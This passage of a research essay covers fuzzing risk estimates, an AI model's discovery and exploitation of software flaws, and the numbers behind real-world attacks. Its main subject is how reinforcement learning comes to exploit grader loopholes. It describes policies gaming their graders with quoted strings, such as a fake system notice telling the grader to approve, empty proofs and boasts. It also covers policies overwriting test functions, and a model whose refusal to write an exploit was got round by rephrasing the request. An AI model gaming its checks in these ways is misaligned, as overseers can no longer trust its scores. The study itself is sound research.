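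The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high, because many tools count the individual blocks of code that an input reaches instead of whole paths, and blocks depend on one another. An input that enters a rarely used part of a program may reach a thousand new blocks at once, and Good-Turing counts each as a separate rare discovery. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. After 99 inputs, four blocks have been reached only once. The hundredth input raises that number to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability.

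Their solution, which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, is to count inputs instead of blocks. They count the inputs that reached at least one block that no other input reached. In the example, three of the 100 inputs did, which gives a sensible estimate of 3%.

The correction made a large difference in tests of blind fuzzing on eight real programs. For SQLite, a widely used database, the actual chance of covering new code fell to one in a thousand after an average of 6.4 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, but Good-Turing took 356 minutes, so a tester relying on Good-Turing would have continued for almost six hours longer than necessary. The correction helped much less with libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. The actual chance fell to the chosen limit in under two minutes, but the new estimate took more than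 nine hours to reach it.

Estimates of the risk from actual bugs are much rougher. Lee and Böhme compared both methods with the measured residual risk in four programs where blind fuzzing finds bugs. Across the programs, the average error was 38 to 348 times the measured risk for the new estimate and 124 to more than 3,500 times for Good-Turing. A method that observes only new code cannot avoid most of the remaining error, because most new code is harmless.

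Counting inputs instead of blocks doesn't remove adaptive bias. Lee and Böhme therefore combined their correction with an existing method for coverage-guided fuzzers, which makes a separate estimate for each saved input. The combined method's estimates were better than those of the existing method alone but still typically about 30 times too high. A competing method, which counts only what has happened since the fuzzer last saved an input, gave estimates that were typically more than 2,000 times too low. An estimate that is too high wastes computing time, but one that is too low could persuade a developer that a program is much safer than it is. So for the kind of fuzzer that most people use, a discovery claim about unknown bugs is uncertain by orders of magnitude, even when the search and its budget are fully specified.

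### The FFmpeg flaw

Browsers, phones and streaming services rely on FFmpeg, a library that encodes and decodes video. Google (2014) described fuzzing FFmpeg continuously for more than two years. The work began on about 500 processor cores with simple changes to sample files and grew to 2,000 cores with more elaborate methods. According to j00ru's slides, his name appeared on 1,493 lines of the project's change log by 2016.

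In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the flaw five million times without catching it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the flaw works.

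The flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into one or more slices. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes looks at a neighboring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. It first fills the table with 65,535, which marks a position as not yet assigned to any slice.

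Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so the largest number it can hold is 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no set limit. If a single frame contains 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535, which also marks an empty position. When the decoder processes a block in that slice at the edge of the frame, it checks whether the neighboring position belongs to the same slice. The two numbers match, so the decoder treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbor, writes outside the memory set aside for the frame, and crashes.

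The choice of marker dates from 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. FFmpeg's developers have since fixed it, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they thanked Anthropic for sending working patches.

Five million runs of the faulty comparison missed the flaw because the comparison gives the wrong answer only when the slice number is 65,535. If those runs had drawn their slice numbers evenly from the 65,536 possible values, they would have hit 65,535 about 76 times. The slice numbers evidently weren't spread evenly. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that makes small changes to real videos will mostly produce files with a handful of slices too. The runs largely repeated the same few cases, so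 we can't set n to five million in the formula as if each run were a fresh chance to find the flaw.

Coverage feedback helps little here. The decoder handles the third slice and the 30,000th with the same code, so a file halfway to triggering the flaw looks much like one with only a few slices. Afl roughly counts how often an input runs each branch, but according to Böhme it groups inputs whose counts don't differ substantially. That might reward a fuzzer for going from two slices to 20, but nothing guides it to exactly 65,536, much as nothing guides it to the password compared in one step.

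The fuzzers missed the flaw because they never produced a file with enough slices to trigger it. The oracle would have caught it from a single such file, since sanitizers detect illegal writes to memory.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview an isolated environment with FFmpeg's source code and a working copy of the program, and asked it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, and tests it by running the program. This approach makes the flaw much easier to find. Anyone who notices that the counter can exceed what the table can hold can work out how many slices cause a collision, then write a short program that builds such a file. Small random changes are very unlikely to produce the 65,536 slices needed, but a program can produce them with a simple loop.

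Reading the code doesn't guarantee success either. Human reviewers had also missed the flaw since 2010. Mythos Preview found it and several other vulnerabilities in FFmpeg over several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000. In a similar search of the operating system OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs for just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they stress that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The waiting-time formula still applies to such a search, but each trial is a whole run instead of a single input, and p is much larger.

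Whether a search finds a flaw also depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in projects from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least severe categories, while two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275. Mythos Preview still caused no crash at more than nine in ten entry points.

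The FFmpeg flaw is one of several that survived long periods of fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that serious vulnerabilities can remain in projects that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes one in libwebp, an image library used in Chrome and Safari. Attackers were already exploiting it, but Google's extensive fuzzing had never flagged it. In both libwebp and FFmpeg, one search found a flaw that another had missed for years.

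Later searches of FFmpeg fit the same pattern. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (tosanjay, 2026) describes a tool that combines a language model with formal logic and also detected the slice flaw. This is weaker evidence than the original discovery, because Anthropic had already disclosed the flaw and the tool's developer knew there was something to find. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* reports that an agent from another company, depthfirst, found 21 more flaws for about $1,000. Anthropic may have already reported some of these privately, but the result suggests that Mythos Preview's search missed some flaws too.

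These cases are a good reason not to trust a safeguard just because one kind of search has failed to break it. A grader might reject millions of randomly altered wrong answers and still accept one that a capable model could construct after reading the grader's code. But the cases don't show that training would find that answer. Mythos Preview had the source code, instructions to look for a vulnerability and a sanitizer to confirm each success. A model in training may never see its grader's code, and its rollouts are usually attempts to solve a task. Its chance of finding the flaw depends on how often those attempts produce the wrong answer that the grader accepts, and neither FFmpeg's five million test runs nor Mythos Preview's success provides an estimate of that.

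## From a known software flaw to an actual attack

Most published software flaws have no recorded use by attackers. Security researchers count attacks separately from flaws and have studied why attackers use only some of them.

### What an attack needs besides a flaw

An outsider can exploit a flaw only if they can reach it. A real bug may be useless to them if the routine containing it only receives data from trusted parts of the same program. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes how the network company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Some AI agents hunted for bugs and others tried to disprove each finding. If a confirmed bug was in shared code, further agents checked every program that used the code to see whether an attacker's input could reach the bug. Cloudflare considers this check the most important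 stage.

A flaw that an attacker can reach may still be of little use to them. The most serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD lets a stranger crash a machine over the network. That could bring down a company's systems, but it doesn't let the stranger read or change what is on them. Carlini and colleagues also think it would be hard to build a working attack on the FFmpeg flaw.

Other defences may also stop an attack. Linux, for example, loads its core code at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that allow illegal memory writes, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. Even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of these into a working remote attack. But when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it combined two to four flaws to take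 full control in nearly a dozen cases.

It is hard to tell from source code alone whether a defence will hold. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives a stranger complete control of certain servers. Carlini and colleagues say they might have expected a standard protection to stop such an attack. They didn't notice that the protection didn't cover that piece of code until the model tried to build the attack.

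Finally, someone has to think the result is worth the effort. A fuzzer provides none of these conditions. It often passes inputs straight to the code under test, so a crash may not show that an outsider could reach the bug. In ordinary security, a human attacker decides that the attack is worthwhile and usually does much of the remaining work.

### How many published flaws attackers use

Most publicly disclosed vulnerabilities receive an identifier in a shared list called CVE. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use each of them in the near future. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, which draws on EPSS research, reports that about 6% of all published vulnerabilities have ever shown signs of use in attacks. That figure dates back to at least July 2024, when IT Security Guru published *6% of All Published CVEs Have Been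 Exploited in the Wild* (2024). *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a range of 5% to 7%.

Counts for a single year are much lower, partly because attackers have had less time to use the flaws. Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report* (2026) reports more than 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025. That year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added 245 to the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, equal to about 0.5% of the number published. The comparison is rough because the catalogue also takes in flaws from earlier years.

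In 2025, the security company VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities to its own list of those known to have been exploited. Of these, 47.7%, or about 420, had 2025 identifiers. That is 0.9% of the vulnerabilities published that year, consistent with the 1% VulnCheck announced. The company also tracked exploit code, meaning programs written to take advantage of a flaw, for 10,480 of the 2025 vulnerabilities, or roughly 22%. Some of that code was AI-generated and didn't work, but the gap between 22% and 1% is still large.

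The figures for actual attacks are probably too low. An attack is counted only if someone notices it, identifies the flaw used and reports it, all of which attackers try to prevent. The counts also depend on who is looking. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* compares its 884 entries, from 518 vendors, with CISA's 245, from 99 vendors, and notes that its evidence often came days, months or even years before CISA's. Recent vulnerabilities look safer than they are because confirmation can come long after the attack. A flaw that attackers use but nobody has published is missing from both the count of attacks and the total number of published flaws.

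Nobody knows how large the undercount is, but it would have to be very large for attackers to be using most known vulnerabilities. Even if VulnCheck had missed nine out of every ten 2025 vulnerabilities that attackers used, those attackers would still have used only about 9% of all 2025 vulnerabilities.

Publishing more flaws also hasn't brought a matching rise in attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication. The company describes this as in line with 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), even though the number of published vulnerabilities grew sharply. Late confirmations may raise the 2026 figure somewhat.

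### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) rates the severity of both at 9.2 out of 10. The flaws were critical, widespread and public, so they are a good test of how much those three things affect whether a known flaw leads to an attack.

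Cloudflare's chief executive reported thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws seemed somewhat harder to exploit than his agency had expected.

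The first confirmed successes were against decoys, servers that researchers set up to attract attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of October 26, a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 attacks that gained control of his decoys, which he had configured to make the attack easy. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs warned that many attempts, a working exploit on one server and successful mass exploitation "are three different things." GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts by October 28 and two confirmed successes, both from the same address and against decoys that GreyNoise had left vulnerable.

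Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported on October 29 that the security company Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls, devices that filter a network's traffic. Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group. CISA declined to comment on Dream's findings. Most of these attacks took place on October 23 and 24, before SC Media UK wrote that there were no known public reports of successful exploitation. Early counts can also be too high. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on October 23 and withdrew the claim two days later.

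Dream's account shows how much work and selection went into the campaign. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls with a search engine for internet-connected devices. They cut the list to about 5,000, then to the 240 that were in four countries and matched their exploit. They had adapted the exploit to that type of firewall and needed a second flaw to gain full control. On 22 of the 24 devices they broke into, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government.

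Some people were able to attack but did not want to. A researcher at the start-up Tolmo told CNBC that his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. The security firm Trail of Bits also had an exploit, which its chief executive said worked on standard configurations, but the firm kept the code private. By contrast, CrowdSec found on October 26 that no public exploit worked reliably on a default set-up.

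The danger didn't end in October. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a related flaw that reopened the same route of attack. By December 3, though, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that the feared wave of mass attacks had not come.

Attacks on another flaw from the same year spread much faster. WordPress, the website software, received a security fix on July 17, and ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports mass exploitation in under 48 hours. The evidence comes from ELLIO's own decoys, which recorded more than 11,500 sessions, some of them including attempts to copy databases or create administrator accounts. A critical severity rating alone therefore doesn't show whether a flaw will lead to widespread attacks within two days or to a few targeted ones. For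 PHP2Shell, dozens of experts told Greig's publication that attackers would need to customize most exploits for their targets, so each additional victim takes more work.

### Measuring discovery and exploitation separately

Anthropic's tests of its models separate the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit it. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Carlini and colleagues asked it to turn them into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in another 29. Because Opus 4.6 had already found the vulnerabilities, the difference between the two results comes only from the models' ability to exploit them.

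The tests on OSS-Fuzz projects support the same conclusion. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and in ten cases it also gained complete control over what the program did next, which Opus 4.6 never did. Even so, it caused about 60 minor crashes for every case of complete control.

A stronger model can therefore do much of the work once needed to turn a flaw into an attack. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them, or over a fifth of the list. That share is far higher than the few percent of all published vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The comparison is loose, because the list contained only one kind of flaw and the attacks started with access to an account on the machine. The model also didn't have to decide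 whether any target was worth attacking, since the researchers had asked for the exploits.

A model can also refuse a task it is able to do. In one of Cloudflare's tests, Mythos Preview found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write a demonstration exploit. The answer changed when Cloudflare's staff rephrased the request.

### The five findings in curl

Sometimes a reported flaw turns out not to be a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts how someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results in May 2026. The model listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities."

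Curl's security team spent several hours on the model's five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. The model also listed about twenty bugs that it did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

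Mythos Preview did better in Anthropic's own checks, where contractors reviewed 198 of its vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Most of Anthropic's published work concerned memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm automatically. The curl scan found none, so people had to decide whether curl was failing to behave as its users had been told it would. Five findings from one project are also too few to estimate a general error rate. Other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the preceding eight to ten months, so the easier bugs had probably already been fixed.

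### Which of these causes apply to a trained AI system

Software security researchers measure exploitation separately from flaws and attribute it to causes that a list of flaws doesn't include. Some of those causes have close counterparts in trained AI systems.

As in software security, whether an AI system can exploit a flaw depends on its access. A coding model can overwrite its tests only if it has permission to edit the file, and developers can remove that permission. It is harder to keep a model away from flaws in a grader's judgement, because the grader scores every answer the model gives. An outsider may need weeks to reach a vulnerable server, whereas a model in training already interacts with the safeguard that scores it. Developers can also add further defences, as they do for software, such as restoring the original test file before scoring.

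**Payoff** also has a counterpart, but it works differently. A crash is usually no use to an attacker until someone builds an exploit around it, whereas a model gets its reward as soon as the grader accepts a wrong answer, without further work. Effort also matters less. The attackers in Dream's account narrowed 19,000 firewalls to 240 because their time was limited, but a training run generates its tens of thousands of rollouts whether or not any flaw is worth pursuing. The low share of software flaws that attackers use is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will exploit its grader, because it partly reflects people's choice of targets, which has no equivalent in training.

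Human attackers have a **motive**, such as money, secrets or influence, before they look for a flaw, and it guides their search. Training has no direct counterpart, since reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating without any such motive if some rollouts happen to cheat and score well. Once a model is trained, a user can supply the purpose, as Anthropic's researchers did when they asked Mythos Preview for exploits. Records of human attacks can't show whether a model would pursue a flaw without being asked, because the people in them had already decided to attack.

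## How reinforcement learning finds a loophole in its reward

A flaw in a grader affects training only if the policy happens to produce an output that triggers the flaw and the grader rewards it. How often this happens at the start of training is a good predictor of which flaw the policy will exploit first, but a much worse predictor of when cheating will become widespread.

### Exposure

Two rates describe a possible exploit before training begins. Its propensity is how often the policy produces it before training has rewarded it. Its false-positive rate is how often the grader accepts it as correct. Multiplying both by N, the number of rollouts in a training step, gives the exploit's exposure, which is the number of rewards it can expect to earn per step at the start:

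exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a training step has 256 rollouts on mathematics problems. In 2% of them, the policy skips the mathematics and writes a boast: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The grader accepts the boast 61% of the time, so its exposure, the expected number of rewarded rollouts, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or 3.1. In another 1%, the policy writes an empty proof: "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems." The grader accepts this 90% of the time, for an exposure of 2.3. The boast earns more rewards despite its lower acceptance rate because the policy writes it twice as often.

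The boast is the greater danger here, but someone who tested only the grader would pick the empty proof. Someone who only counted the policy's outputs would pick the boast, and would still pick it if the grader accepted boasts only 30% of the time. That would be a mistake, because the boast's exposure would then be 1.5, lower than the empty proof's.

By the waiting-time formula, the boast receives its first reward after 82 rollouts on average and the empty proof after 111. Training therefore encounters both flaws within about one step, and after that they differ in how fast their rewards accumulate. The product is an approximation because it assumes the policy is no more likely to produce an exploit on problems where the grader would accept it.

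### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Exposure can explain a puzzling result from an earlier experiment. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with several graders, including a small language model and the same model after extra training in checking answers. With the specially trained grader, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, but an independent check with a stronger model showed no matching improvement and later a steep decline. The policy had started answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

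The policy never exploited the original model, though that model was hardly more robust than the specially trained version. In separate tests, the original model accepted meaningless symbols on 24% of problems and gibberish on 21%, while the specially trained version accepted symbols on 30% and gibberish on 11%. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original model's flaws.

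Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure could predict such outcomes before training. They took 13 kinds of worthless answer from Huang and colleagues, including the boast, the empty proof, the lone brace and a fake system notice with an instruction to approve the answer. A fourteenth, the empty opener "Thought process:", came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For each kind, they chose one exact string and measured how often each of seven graders accepted it on 471 problems. The choice of string matters because a grader's acceptance rate for one string can differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for strings of that kind.

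Their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these patterns unprompted, so they raised its propensity by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the 14 strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers trained three versions of the policy and rotated the shares among them, so that every string had each share once. This kept propensity from correlating with the false-positive rate. They then sampled each version 4,000 times per set of problems to measure how often it produced each pattern.

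Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four graders, three versions of the policy, and hard or easy problems. Another nine used three other graders on hard problems only, and the last three ran without seeding. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row, and they defined the onset as the step of the first of those two tests.

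The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five runs it had neither.

The false-positive rate is more informative than six out of 12 suggests. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. On the 24 runs with the four core graders, this was 97% for exposure, 94% for the false-positive rate and 85% for propensity. It was only 38% for the grader's general accuracy, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Testing a grader therefore separates dangerous flaws from harmless ones fairly well, but it often fails to identify which dangerous flaw the model will exploit first.

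The results also fit the difference between the two graders. The specially trained grader accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. When training began from the same starting policies on hard problems, the specially trained grader was exploited in all three runs and the original in one of three. That was the only run with the original grader in which any pattern's exposure reached the level seen in other exploited runs.

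That level was 1.92 rewards per step. No pattern with lower exposure took hold in the main runs. Ten patterns exceeded it on hard problems without taking hold, and nine of those lost out to a pattern with higher exposure in the same run. The level probably depends on run length, since a slower pattern might take hold with more than 300 steps.

The policy also collected many rewards from each pattern, between 234 and 804, before the onset of exploitation. It needed a similar number, about 300, to start exploiting a grader that the researchers had deliberately built to accept any answer outside the usual box. If onset requires a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the time to onset, and the measured onsets came close to this. The fitted relation predicts onset at about step 280 for an exposure of 1, at step 87 for the boast in the example above and at step 119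 for the empty proof.

The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they do not count as 12 independent tests. Six later runs, each with its own starting policy, are a cleaner test. Lyu and colleagues seeded two patterns in each run, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training.

Two of these runs closely resemble the worked example. The grader accepted the boast 61% of the time and the empty proof 90% of the time, but the policies produced the boast in about 2.1% of rollouts and the empty proof in about 0.5%. The boast therefore had an exposure of 3.3 or 3.4, compared with 1.4 or less for the empty proof, and it took hold first in both runs, at steps 60 and 50. In two other runs, the policy wrote the fake system notice more often than the empty proof, but the grader accepted the notice only a third as often,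 and the empty proof took hold first. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all six runs.

Starting exposure doesn't predict which exploit lasts. In one of the two boast runs, the empty proof began spreading 20 steps after the boast and had replaced it by the end. In both runs that paired the lone brace with "Thought process:", the second exploit to spread also replaced the first, having started 10 steps after it in one run and 130 in the other. The later exploits had starting exposures of only 0.9 to 1.5, but the grader accepted them more often than the exploits they replaced.

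This happens because training compares each rollout with others for the same problem. Early on, most of those are honest attempts. Once the policy answers nearly every problem with the boast, about 61% of rollouts earn a reward, and another boast is just average. An empty proof that succeeds 90% of the time does better than average, so training strengthens it as long as the policy still produces it. In the other boast run, the empty proof had disappeared from the outputs by then, and the boast stayed dominant.

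### Why it happened only on hard problems

None of the runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even with exposures as high as 9.4. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems, and in seven of those pairs the run on hard problems led to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight tries, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times.

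The difference follows from how GRPO weights rewards. Suppose a share q of the eight rollouts for a problem pass. A pass earns 1, which is 1 − q above the group's average, and the group's standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the weight of a pass:

weight = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

When one rollout in eight passes, it has a weight of about 2.5, as calculated earlier. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable graders accepted 19% to 23% of rollouts on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had a weight of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem but only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one, where many correct answers also passed.

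An exploit gets a negative weight when the grader rejects it. If the grader accepts an exploit with probability a, its average weight is roughly (a − q)/√(q(1 − q)). For the boast, a is 0.61. On hard problems with q = 0.21, its average weight is about +1, so training promotes it. On easy problems with q = 0.64, its average weight is slightly below zero, so training slightly discourages it even though it earns a reward on most attempts.

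This calculation also helps explain the one wrong prediction among the four runs in which the researchers blocked a pattern with a rule. Exposure counts rewards but doesn't measure how much each one changes the policy. Based on exposure, the next exploit should have been the fake system notice, but the grader accepted the notice only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's answers in general. The notice had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt, and it never spread.

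The comparison between hard and easy problems isn't perfectly controlled, because the two sets also had different mixes of sources. But the weights differed by about the same factor when Lyu and colleagues looked at one source alone. Difficulty may also raise a model's propensity to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote their training examples, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution.

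### What happens without seeding

All of this exploitation started from policies that researchers had taught to produce the patterns. Before seeding, Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from the original policy, and only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns. At that rate, a step of 256 rollouts would contain 0.028 matching answers on average. Even if a grader accepted every match, all the patterns together would earn about eight rewards in 300 steps, whereas the quickest pattern in the main runs needed 234 rewards. At a constant rate, reaching 234 would take about 8,400 steps.

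The three unseeded runs showed no exploitation, although they used hard problems and the most vulnerable of the four core graders. Every seeded run with the same grader and problems led to exploitation. The only difference was how often the policy produced the wrong answers that the grader would accept.

Policies can also learn to exploit a grader without seeding. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained had no seeding, was several times larger and ran for longer. Zhao and colleagues discovered their pattern when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution", which the 72-billion-parameter grader kept accepting. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) saw unseeded policies converge on exploiting one grader's flaws in five of ten runs on one set of problems and three of ten on another, but the unseeded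 policies did not exploit a known flaw in a different grader.

Model families also differ in how likely they are to cheat at the start of training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat on coding problems unless the prompt asked them to look for ways to cheat. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on some exploits made them use other exploits more often, whether or not the prompt asked for this. Lyu and colleagues used a small Qwen model, so their unseeded result may not hold for other families.

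Seeding can also happen by accident. In the study by Khalifa and colleagues, 1.2% of the training examples were cheats because the researchers had kept every example that passed the tests. In a further experiment, they used 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Three small models began cheating later when the share was 5% than when it was higher. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every share. Yet a larger model from the same family, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly cheated after training on the original examples, with their 1.2% share. A few bad examples can raise a model's propensity to cheat enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it, but they don't always.

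The exposure result comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues could detect only the 14 patterns they already knew, and a larger policy might find others. In the main runs, the seeded strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than accidental contamination would normally produce. The later runs, with 3% to 3.8%, were more realistic but covered only three pairs of patterns and two graders.

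### How soon a policy takes up a bias

Many graders give a score instead of a pass or fail. For essays or medical advice, the grader may be a language model that scores answers against written criteria, and its flaws are biases that raise the score of certain answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL in which they could add one known bias at a time. One judge scores each answer normally, and a second adds 0.5 to the score if the answer has a particular feature. Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the score separately, they could see when the model being trained began to gain from the bias instead of from better answers.

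One experiment tested four reward biases: a preference for particular words, for blessings and reassuring sign-offs, for praise of the answer itself, and for a fixed format. A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with each bias on an instruction-following task and a health task, and exploitation occurred in six of the eight combinations. Exploitation was counted as starting once the score had clearly diverged from the unbiased score and the favoured feature had become common among the best-scoring answers, which happened between steps 68 and 478.

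Wang and colleagues distinguish how easily a policy discovers a bias, which they judge by when the behaviour starts, from how fast the behaviour then grows. They link discovery to an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer contains the favoured feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio of 0.5 means its odds are half as high in good answers. They calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began.

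| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings and sign-offs | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, onset came later when the ratio was lower. If a feature is common in good answers, training that favours those answers also makes the feature more common, so the policy collects more bonuses. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so training that favoured good answers discouraged it, and the bonus had to overcome that pressure first.

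The pattern is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the odds ratio leaves out how common the feature was initially, which probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy left two biases unexploited, blessings in the instruction task and the fixed format in the health task, because the behaviour was too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in time. The unseeded mathematics runs produced no exploitation for the same reason.

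Once exploitation began, the favoured feature became at least 40% more frequent over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed format. The researchers suggest that this format was hard for the policy to produce. When they asked the original model for each feature, it produced the other three in 95% to 100% of trials but the format in only 66%. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to the speed of growth. In the format run, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the best-scoring answers at every bonus size, though growth started earlier with a larger bonus. Difficulty is a likely explanation for the slow growth, but one slow case is not enough to establish it.

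### When cheating becomes dominant

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when cheating takes over a training run. They collected 325 runs, with more than 19 million rollouts, in which models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. The runs used 33 combinations of starting model, problem order and training settings. In most runs, the loophole was similar to an editable test file. The prompt said that a function called *run_tests()* would evaluate the solution but didn't show it, so a model could write its own version and pass. In the other runs, a model could pass by memorizing the examples in the prompt.

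Onset here means the first step at which at least half of all rollouts cheat, a much higher threshold than the five-point rise that Lyu and colleagues used. By this measure, the starting rate of cheating did not determine onset on its own. One policy that cheated more often before training took longer to reach onset than another that had hardly cheated. Policies with the same starting rate also differed in onset when the recipe changed.

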